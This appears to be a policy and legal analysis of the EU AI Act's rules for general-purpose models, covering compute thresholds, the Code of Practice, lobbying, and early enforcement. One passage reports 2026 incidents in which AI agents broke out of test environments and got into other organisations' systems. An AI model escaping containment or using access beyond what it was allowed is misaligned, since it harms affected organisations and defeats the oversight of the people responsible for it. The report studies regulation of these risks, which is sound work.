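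A developer might train a model for 78 days on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 35% utilisation.

- The chips together perform 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 5.6 × 10^18 operations per second.
- 78 days is about 6.74 million seconds.
- The total is 5.6 × 10^18 × 6.74 × 10^6, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The training run passes 10^25 floating-point operations on the 21st day. But the developer knew when it reserved the chips that this would happen, so under the Commission's interpretation it should have notified the Commission before the run began.

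These numbers resemble a real case. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, lists the same figure. The architecture method gives the same result. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. With Llama's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is around 5 × 10^26, about 25 times the outside estimate for GPT-4.

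When a training run is close to the threshold, the estimate of utilisation can determine which tier the developer falls into. With 4,000 chips and everything else unchanged, the developer in the example would reach 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and stay in the lower tier. If utilisation were 40% instead of 35%, the same run would reach about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer would have all the duties of the upper tier. Few companies are likely to be this close to the threshold, but those that are have a reason to choose the lower estimate.

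Under Recital 111, the compute total includes the main training run and other work meant to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Thresholds should also be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, according to the recital's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### How many models are above the line

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* said in December 2024 that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. Training a model at the systemic-risk threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

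Later counts of the models themselves conflict. In April 2026 Tech Jack Solutions, a website that covers AI compliance, reported that 12 notable models in Epoch AI's database had crossed the threshold. A month later its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* reported more than 30. The lower figure is hard to believe, because Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 by June 2025. The true number in late 2026 is probably well above 30. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

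The number of companies has grown more slowly. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said officials had sent safety questions to about 10 firms with the most advanced models. The firms included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

The threshold still identifies roughly the right companies, since firms that train frontier models far exceed it, but it is much worse at identifying the most capable models. GPT-4 was the leading model when negotiators chose the number. A model that only equals GPT-4 is now far from the frontier but would still be in the systemic-risk tier, where models differ by a factor of fifty or more in training computation.

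Models below the threshold can also outperform older ones above it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough detail about its V3 model of December 2024 for a rough estimate of its training compute. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, yet V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard benchmarks. Unless the Commission designated it, a model like this would have only the lower tier's duties.

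### What every provider has to do

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives every provider of a GPAI model four duties, and an exemption for open-source models removes two of them:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act
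- adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' decisions to opt out of text and data mining
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

Providers also have to cooperate with the authorities, and under Article 54 those outside the EU must appoint a representative within it.

The recruitment-software firm from the earlier example now has a legal claim to information, which the 2021 proposal did not give it, but it may not get the information it most needs. Annex XI, on the documentation for authorities, includes the methods a developer used to detect biases in its data. Annex XII, on the documentation for customers, covers the type and origin of the data and how the developer cleaned it, but has no entry for biases. If the model scores women lower, the firm would have a good argument that this is a "limitation"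 it was entitled to know about, but it might have to find the problem first. The article does not require the developer to correct the bias.

Customers don't automatically become providers when they adapt a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification or fine-tuning should count as a new model. The July guidelines set the threshold at more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the Llama-sized model above, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than a firm would use to adapt it to rank CVs.

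The two documentation duties do not apply to an open-source model if the provider releases it under a free licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and makes public its weights (the trained parameters), its architecture and information on its use. The provider must also not earn money from the model. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a law firm's note, explains that charging for technical support, training or maintenance can count as earning money.

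The exemption suits a research group that can't keep up with its users, a case that LAION's open-source developers raised in 2023. But if the recruitment-software firm builds on an open model, it can examine the weights without being able to tell from them where the training data came from. The law gives it no right to the documentation, only access to the public summary.

Under Article 53, the open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company that releases such a model openly still has to document it and meet the additional duties for that tier. Because the company cannot recall downloaded copies, nearly all the useful testing has to happen before release.

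### The additional duties in Article 55

*Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.
- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
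- **Incidents.** It must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

When enforcement began, the Commission said the harms it had in mind included chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

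The article does not set a level of risk above which a company may not release a model. A provider could mitigate a risk, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and release the model without anyone's approval. The Act does not require outside testing, and its recital on testing allows either internal or independent external testing.

It is also unclear how far the duties cover a model that is never released to the public. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the Commission's FAQ, however, a model can count as on the market if it is used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A laboratory that used a powerful model only for its own research could probably argue that the rules did not apply, even though some of the worst scenarios,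 such as loss of control, could begin in such a laboratory.

### Codes, fines and the first requests

Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and supporting codes of practice at EU level. The first code was due by May 2025. If no adequate code existed by that August, the 2024 text let the Commission write common rules itself.

Providers can rely on a code under Article 56 to show that they comply, until a harmonised standard replaces it. A harmonised standard is a technical norm written by a European standards body, and following one gives a provider a legal presumption of conformity, which following a code does not. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes in place of legal duties, but under the enacted law a provider that leaves the code still has all the same duties.

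Only the European Commission can enforce these rules. Article 101 of the AI Act lets it fine a provider that, intentionally or negligently, breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, ignores a request for corrective measures or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

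The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less. The Act's general penalty clause, Article 99, limits small firms to the lower of the two maximums, but Article 101 has no such rule. In principle, a start-up with €30 million in annual turnover could be fined half that amount. A fine that large is unlikely, because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and hear the provider first, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

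The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have two more years to comply. The European Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. These include requesting information, evaluating models, and restricting or recalling them. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with companies as the "first tool of choice".

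Formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers. The requests on safety concerned security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Virkkunen said that the Commission had also sent companies guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The Commission may be using the requests to obtain some of the outside scrutiny that legislators did not make compulsory, but it has not yet tested how far Article 55 supports this.

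### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission's consolidated text of that date marks no changes in Articles 51, 52, 53 or 101. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP and the maximum fines are the same.

The Omnibus changed the rules around these articles more than the articles themselves. It postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, built the underlying model.

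The postponement reverses the position in the 2021 proposal. The model's maker already has binding duties, but the recruitment-software firm does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027.

### Systemic risk, high risk and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large online platforms to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" from their services, including effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security and public health. The AI Act adopted the term and the basic duty. It also follows the earlier law in using a measurable quantity to identify the companies with the heaviest duties and in making the Commission mainly responsible for supervising them.

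| | High-risk AI system | GPAI model with systemic risk | Very large platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
| What decides the class | Intended use | Capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Main duty | Meet set requirements for the product | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
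| Step before release | Conformity assessment and CE marking | Notification, with no certificate | Risk assessment before critical new functions |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent certifier in some cases | Commission evaluation; no compulsory audit | Yearly independent audit; data access for vetted researchers |
| Main supervisor | National authorities | Commission | Commission |
| Highest fine for breaches of these duties | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 6% of turnover |

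The Digital Services Act bases its systemic-risk rules on a platform's reach, while the AI Act bases its rules on a model's capability. The platform rules therefore suit harms that grow with the audience, such as disinformation, and the AI rules suit harms that one skilled misuser could cause. Legislators did not carry over the Digital Services Act's compulsory audits or researchers' access, which let outsiders check a company's own account of its risks.

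Whether a system is high-risk still depends on its use, regardless of the underlying model's tier. A hiring tool is high-risk whichever model it uses, and a spam filter does not become high-risk because it uses a model with systemic risk.

### Legal criticism and the replies

Legal scholars and policy analysts have objected mainly to using compute as a measure of risk. In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends it as the most suitable approach at present because providers can estimate it fairly easily. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists the developments that weaken this proxy: more efficient training, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It also describes the Commission as short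 of resources, which matters because the Act relied on designation to cover capable models below the compute threshold.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number is only a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and that other laws and the rules on use can deal with downstream harms. This is a good argument for a filter, but it is less convincing for the AI Act, because crossing the threshold triggers all the duties in Article 55 unless the provider successfully argues that its model is an exception.

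CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticised the thresholds as a significant shift from the Act's original design, which defined AI systems in technologically neutral terms, judged them in context and made the providers of systems mainly accountable. Thresholds based on a single measure tie the law to a particular way of building AI. The law counts the computation used in training, which will be the wrong measure if developers gain more by letting a model compute longer when it answers a question than by training it longer.

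The Act's text partly addresses CERRE's objection. Compute creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the upper tier, and a model can also enter because benchmarks show high-impact capabilities. These alternatives are neutral enough, though companies and officials are likely to rely on compute because it is the one number that is easy to check. The upper tier deliberately departs from the principle of judging AI in context, since someone who wants help with a weapon can use the model directly.

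Carey (2025) raises a different objection in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the Act builds uncertainty about general-purpose models into the law instead of resolving it. He sees "systemic risk" less as a concrete threshold for intervention than as a stand-in for what nobody yet knows about these models. The criticism fits Article 55 better than Article 51, because a company can work out with reasonable confidence whether it is in the tier but not how much mitigation is enough, and it can be fined for getting that wrong. But a precise rule written in 2023 would probably be out of date by now, so the law needed some vagueness to last. How much the vagueness matters depends on whether the code makes the duties specific.

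Critics and defenders of the threshold mostly agree that it needs updating. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency. The Commission does this by delegated act, which the Parliament and the Council can block but not rewrite. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computation brings ordinary models above it, which is a reason to raise it.

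Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. Since Article 52 already allows a rebuttal, they presumably wanted an easier one to use. A higher threshold would remove outdated models from the tier, but it would also leave efficient models such as DeepSeek's further below it.

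The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review", and the review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi wrote in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one.

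## How the Code of Practice filled in the provisions

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify how, or when a provider has done enough. The negotiators left both questions to a code of practice, which neither the Council nor Parliament had asked for in its position on the Act. The idea entered the talks in November 2023, through the non-paper from France, Germany and Italy and the Commission's compromise. A code let the negotiators agree on binding duties without agreeing on test methods that nobody had developed yet. By the time the Code was ready, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

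### Thirteen chairs and three drafts

On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office invited people to take part in drafting the Code and opened a consultation that received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September.

The Office set up four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern every GPAI provider. The other three dealt with models that pose systemic risk, covering how to identify and assess the risks, reduce them by technical means, and manage them within companies. The Office appointed 13 independent experts as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the text themselves after reading the participants' comments. Unlike the bodies that write harmonised standards, which have to look for consensus, the chairs could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and sometimes did.

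- **14 November 2024.** The first draft had 36 pages and included a list of systemic risks.
- **19 December 2024.** The second draft grew to 66 pages and added key performance indicators, which would have measured how well a company kept each promise.
- **11 March 2025.** The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators. It had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk.
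- **10 July 2025.** The final Code came out more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May, in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The AI Office itself wrote the template for the public summary of training content, so every provider has to use it, including those that don't sign the Code.

### Which risks a provider has to assess

All the versions required providers to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence and large-scale manipulation. The changes concerned three other risks:

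| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Automation of AI research | Required | Not a separate risk | Not a separate risk | Not a separate risk |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Only if the provider finds it systemic |

In the final Code, loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code still mentions automated AI research, but as a capability that could lead to other risks.

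The dispute was mostly about discrimination. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that the second draft had introduced a weaker, optional category of "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. Google and Microsoft then asked governments, in identical wording, to move large-scale discrimination into that category. The third draft did so, requiring providers to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

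The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The second draft already included an AI Office note pointing to the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The chairs could have dropped discrimination for that legal reason alone, since small and old models discriminate too.

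Later in March, people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former MEPs. In fact there were seven, including the rapporteur Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, and the eighth was Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", which they had never intended. They made two legal arguments:

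- The drafters had confused the test for putting a model in the upper tier with the risks that its provider must then assess. Once a model is in the tier, they argued, its provider has to assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights.
- Only legislators can decide the essential rules of an EU law, so a code cannot narrow them.

They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

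Their testimony about what the negotiators intended deserves weight, because the final talks had added fundamental rights to the definition. But the letter quoted the part of Article 3(65) that lists the protected interests and left out the part that limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities. The dispute depends on how much that limit excludes. The risk from a chatbot that manipulates voters better than any earlier model probably falls within the definition, while the risk from a model that scores women's CVs lower probably does not.

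The final Code moved partway towards the negotiators' position. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must compile a list of potential systemic risks from several types, including risks to fundamental rights and society. They must pay particular attention to the four named risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Leading MEPs responded fairly positively, calling the result a compromise that kept the core protections. The provider still decides whether a risk outside the four is systemic. In the hiring example, the language model's provider would have to consider discrimination but could conclude that it need not do more.

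### Access to the drafters

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded instead that developers had an advantage from the start.

Google was right about the numbers. More than 1,000 stakeholders had expressed interest, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list for the workshops with developers, which suggests that the list had about 30 names. The other participants therefore outnumbered those on the list by more than ten to one.

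But the participants never voted, so numbers mattered less than contact with the people writing the text. Developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, and sources told the two watchdogs that the other participants never received the promised minutes. Most organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants in these meetings could not unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got a workshop after the third draft, but officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

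Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had used the same channels. The workshops make that hard to accept. A better defence is that the Act treats the groups differently, since Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Only providers have to follow the rules, and they know most about the technology. Chairs could also meet anyone who asked, but large companies could make far more use of this than groups in which one or two people followed the whole process.

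The watchdogs also criticised the contractors that helped the AI Office. Wavestone, a French consultancy, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. The contractors' work included summarising comments for the drafters, which gave them some influence over what the chairs saw. The investigation did not identify any comment they had distorted.

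The copyright chapter, which BusinessEurope called "make or break," drew the hardest lobbying. Earlier drafts had required companies to check third-party datasets for copyright problems, and Google and Microsoft argued that this reversed the burden of proof. The third draft only required companies to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about the data.

In April the American government's mission to the EU criticised the Code in a letter to the Commission, and Bloomberg reported that it had also pushed for a pause in applying the Act.

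### What safety researchers contributed

Safety researchers helped write the Code. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in training the largest models, chaired the group on technical mitigation. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, lead author of the July 2023 paper that had suggested 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold, was a vice-chair of the group on internal governance.

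Their presence probably helps explain why loss of control stayed on the list in every version. It is difficult to trace particular clauses to particular people, because all the chairs had to sign a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval. Comparing the Code with earlier demands gives a rough idea of what safety advocates obtained:

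- **Outside testing, mostly accepted.** Independent evaluators must test a model in addition to the company's own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted external evaluation.
- **Certification before release, rejected.** Under the Code the company decides, not the outside certifier that the Future of Life Institute had wanted.
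- **Automated AI research, mostly rejected.** It lost its place as a risk that every provider had to assess separately.

### What the Safety and Security chapter asks of a provider

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it and plans a new frontier model has to go through these steps:

1. **Write a framework.** The company describes how it will assess and reduce risks, including the points during development at which it will run extra evaluations. It finishes this document at the latest four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and two weeks before release.
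2. **Identify the risks.** It lists the systemic risks that the model could pose, always including the four named ones, and writes scenarios of how each could happen.
3. **Analyse them.** It gathers information, evaluates the model, brings in the outside evaluators, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, mostly in terms of what the model can do. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.
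5. **Mitigate and repeat.** If the risks are too high, it adds safeguards, such as filtering the training data or restricting who can use the model, and goes through the assessment again. It must also protect the model's weights against theft, including by its own staff.
6. **Report to the AI Office.** It submits a model report that explains its evaluations, its mitigations and its reasons for going ahead.
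7. **Watch the model after release.** It monitors how the model behaves and reports serious incidents within fixed periods. These range from two days after learning of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the limit is five days.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes steps 2 to 5 as a cycle that continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The main weakness is step 4, because each company chooses its own limits. A company with a high tolerance for risk could follow the whole procedure and still release a model that a more cautious competitor would hold back. The chapter partly compensates for this by requiring methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The AI Office can therefore object if a company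 tests less thoroughly than its competitors, but would find it harder to object to how much risk the company accepts.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 also requires the company to divide responsibility for all this among four roles: oversight, ownership of the risks, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report came out in October 2026, more than a year after companies had signed the Code, and includes a checklist because this part of the Code needed clarifying.

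The other two chapters are much shorter. The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter requires companies that collect data from the web to respect machine-readable signals such as robots.txt files, avoid websites flagged for copyright infringement, and give rightsholders a contact point for complaints, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

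### Who signed, and who refused

On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board assessed the Code as adequate, which allowed companies to rely on it, and the Commission published the first signatories. Euronews counted 26, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic signed too. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission had said it would mainly check whether signatories kept their commitments. Companies that had not signed might receive more requests for information.

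Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that Europe was heading in the wrong direction. It had already described the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper. Meta still has all the legal duties that the Code is meant to help companies meet.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the longest and has the most detailed rules on risk. It declined the chapters on documentation and copyright. This fits BusinessEurope's view that copyright was the sensitive part. The Commission accepted the partial signature, although Article 56 mentions only the reverse case, in which providers of models without systemic risk sign up to only the general duties.

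An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's list of signatories has 28 companies. Many are small firms unlikely to train a model anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, and at least six were missing from the list by September. The companies that matter most for the safety chapter are the few that train frontier models. Most of the American companies in this group had signed at least that chapter, but no Chinese developer was among the 28.

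### The first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, shortly after the first serious incidents that tested the rules. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

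Besides its late August safety requests, the AI Office sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, Mondaq reports.

Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler writes that these were headed "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system that the Office supervises, though the Office can fine it for a misleading answer. Model providers may not have the same freedom, because Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request among the grounds for a fine. Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the safety requests by November, so the question has not mattered for those requests so far.

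The Commission's tone hardened in September. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the limits of the Act

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. According to the summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Office wanted to know, among other things, whether the models ran in environments they could not escape from.

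Lawyers doubted that the Act covered these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

The purpose of the rules gives the official's view some support, since an agent that breaks into a company's servers does the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. However, the text of the exemption weighs against that view. The Commission could avoid the problem by concentrating on models already on sale. A company that lost control of its agents in testing may also have weak safeguards for its commercial products, and Article 55 clearly covers those products. Signatories have also promised to assess risks throughout a model's development, but a voluntary code cannot extend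 the scope of the law.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Diário de Notícias). The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen thought that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for the Code, because its reporting deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident.

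Virkkunen also said that the law obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts for testing. The Act itself does not require this. For now the Code is the firmer basis for the demand, but it binds only the companies that signed it. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she described formal investigations as a possible next step, so the "investigation" reported in October was probably still at the information-gathering stage. Hardwareluxx noted that month that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty.

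Safety groups want stronger enforcement. In November, The Future Society, the French group CeSIA and the think tank Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders, joined by two MEPs and by researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they asked the Commission to be ready to move from requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about computation and test results.

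The Commission has begun to build some of that capacity. It has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. It has also hired a consortium led by the consultancy Capgemini to develop tests of cyber risk and assess models on request. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* suggests that this could lead to compulsory audits before release. A general requirement for such audits would probably need new legislation. The consortium includes Wavestone, whose ties to Microsoft the watchdogs had criticised during the drafting of the Code.

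## How much of the outcome advocacy explains

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for binding duties on the makers of general-purpose AI, and some such duties have applied since August 2025. FLI and its allies wanted these kinds of rules, but so did many officials, and OpenAI released ChatGPT halfway through the process. Comparing the requests with the result is a reasonable start, but it can't show who caused the result.

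### Three ways to measure influence

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) treats influence as a causal link between what an actor wants and what decision-makers do, and reviews three methods of detecting it.

Researchers measure preference attainment by listing what a group asked for, mostly from documents, and assessing how close the decision came. This method works for many groups at once and does not depend on anyone's memory, but it does not show what happened between the request and the decision. A group that lost ground may have prevented something worse, and a group that already had public opinion on its side may look more powerful than it was. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* found that assessments of success also change depending on whether researchers account for the reversion point, the policy that applies if no decision passes.

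Process tracing follows the causal steps within one case. The researcher looks at what a group wanted, whom it could reach, how officials responded, whether the text changed, and whether the group was pleased with the result. Dür's example is a study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that committed member states to a single market. The study relied on the group's access to leaders, the reappearance of its ideas in decisions, and the timing. Researchers can use this method to weigh rival causes, but lobbying often happens in private, so they can mistake a lack of documents for a lack of influence. They also have no standard measure of influence. One study judged that an oil companies' forum had little influence because it had affected only technical questions, although it had fended off a compensation fund it opposed.

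The third method is to ask the groups themselves or well-informed observers. Their answers can cover influence that left no written record. But a group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against it. On EU trade policy, Dür reports, nonprofits complained that business had all the influence and business complained about the nonprofits. Google and the watchdogs later did much the same over the Code of Practice.

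Dür recommends combining the methods, since they fail in different ways.

### FLI's demands against the final law

The table lists each demand in the Future of Life Institute's May 2022 draft articles. A demand counts as met if the law contains it in substance for ordinary models as well as the most capable ones. It counts as partly met if the law applies it only to the most capable models or includes a weaker form of it. The middle column shows how the demands fare by the same criteria in Article 28b, Parliament's text on foundation models.

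| FLI's demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3: define general-purpose AI by what it can do, and cover it by default | Partly: duties for foundation models only | Met |
| Article 4a(a): accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Met | Partly: cybersecurity, upper tier only |
| Article 4a(b): other high-risk requirements as far as possible | Partly: no logging or human oversight | Partly: documentation for most models, risk mitigation for the upper tier |
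| Article 4a(c): assess foreseeable misuse | Met | Partly: upper tier only |
| Article 4a(d): instructions and safety information for the supply chain | Met | Met, except for open models in the lower tier |
| Article 4a(e): regular checks for new risks | Partly: performance and safety throughout the model's life | Partly: upper tier only |
| Article 4a(f): registration in the EU database | Met | Partly: upper tier notifies the Commission, which publishes a list |
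| Article 4b: outside assessment before release | Not met | Not met |
| Article 4c: the original developer is a provider, along with companies that adapt its system | Met | Met |
| **Total** | **5 met, 3 partly, 1 not** | **3 met, 5 partly, 1 not** |

With half a point for each partial success, FLI scores 5.5 out of 9, or 61%. It would have scored 72% under Parliament's text and 0% under the Commission's 2021 proposal.

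These percentages look more precise than they are. FLI got 33% of what it wanted if only full successes count, and 89% if partial successes count in full. A stricter scorer could also mark down the information duty because of its exemption for open models, and registration because notifying the Commission is not the same as registering. Those two changes would lower the total to 50%.

The list also omits a concern for which FLI drafted no article. Its May paper repeated ALLAI's warning that companies building on a model would be fully responsible for any damage, without a proper way to seek redress from the developer. The AI Act did not solve this, and the Commission later withdrew a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed both FLI's Risto Uuk and the rapporteur Brando Benifei about the renewed calls for liability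 rules. Having a sympathetic MEP was evidently not enough to get these rules adopted.

### A rights group and three governments

For the rights side, the most useful document is the April 2023 brief that the AI Now Institute wrote with Mozilla and others.

| Demand in the April 2023 brief | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Cover a wide range of systems, not only chatbots | Partly: the definition is broad, but most facial analysis and welfare models fall outside it |
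| Duties for developers however customers use the model | Met |
| Accountability for training data and design | Partly: public summary and copyright policy, but no duty to correct bias |
| No escape through terms that rule out high-risk uses | Met |
| Broad scrutiny by researchers and civil society | Partly: they could comment on the Code, but have no right of access to models |
| **Total** | **2 met, 3 partly, 0 not** |

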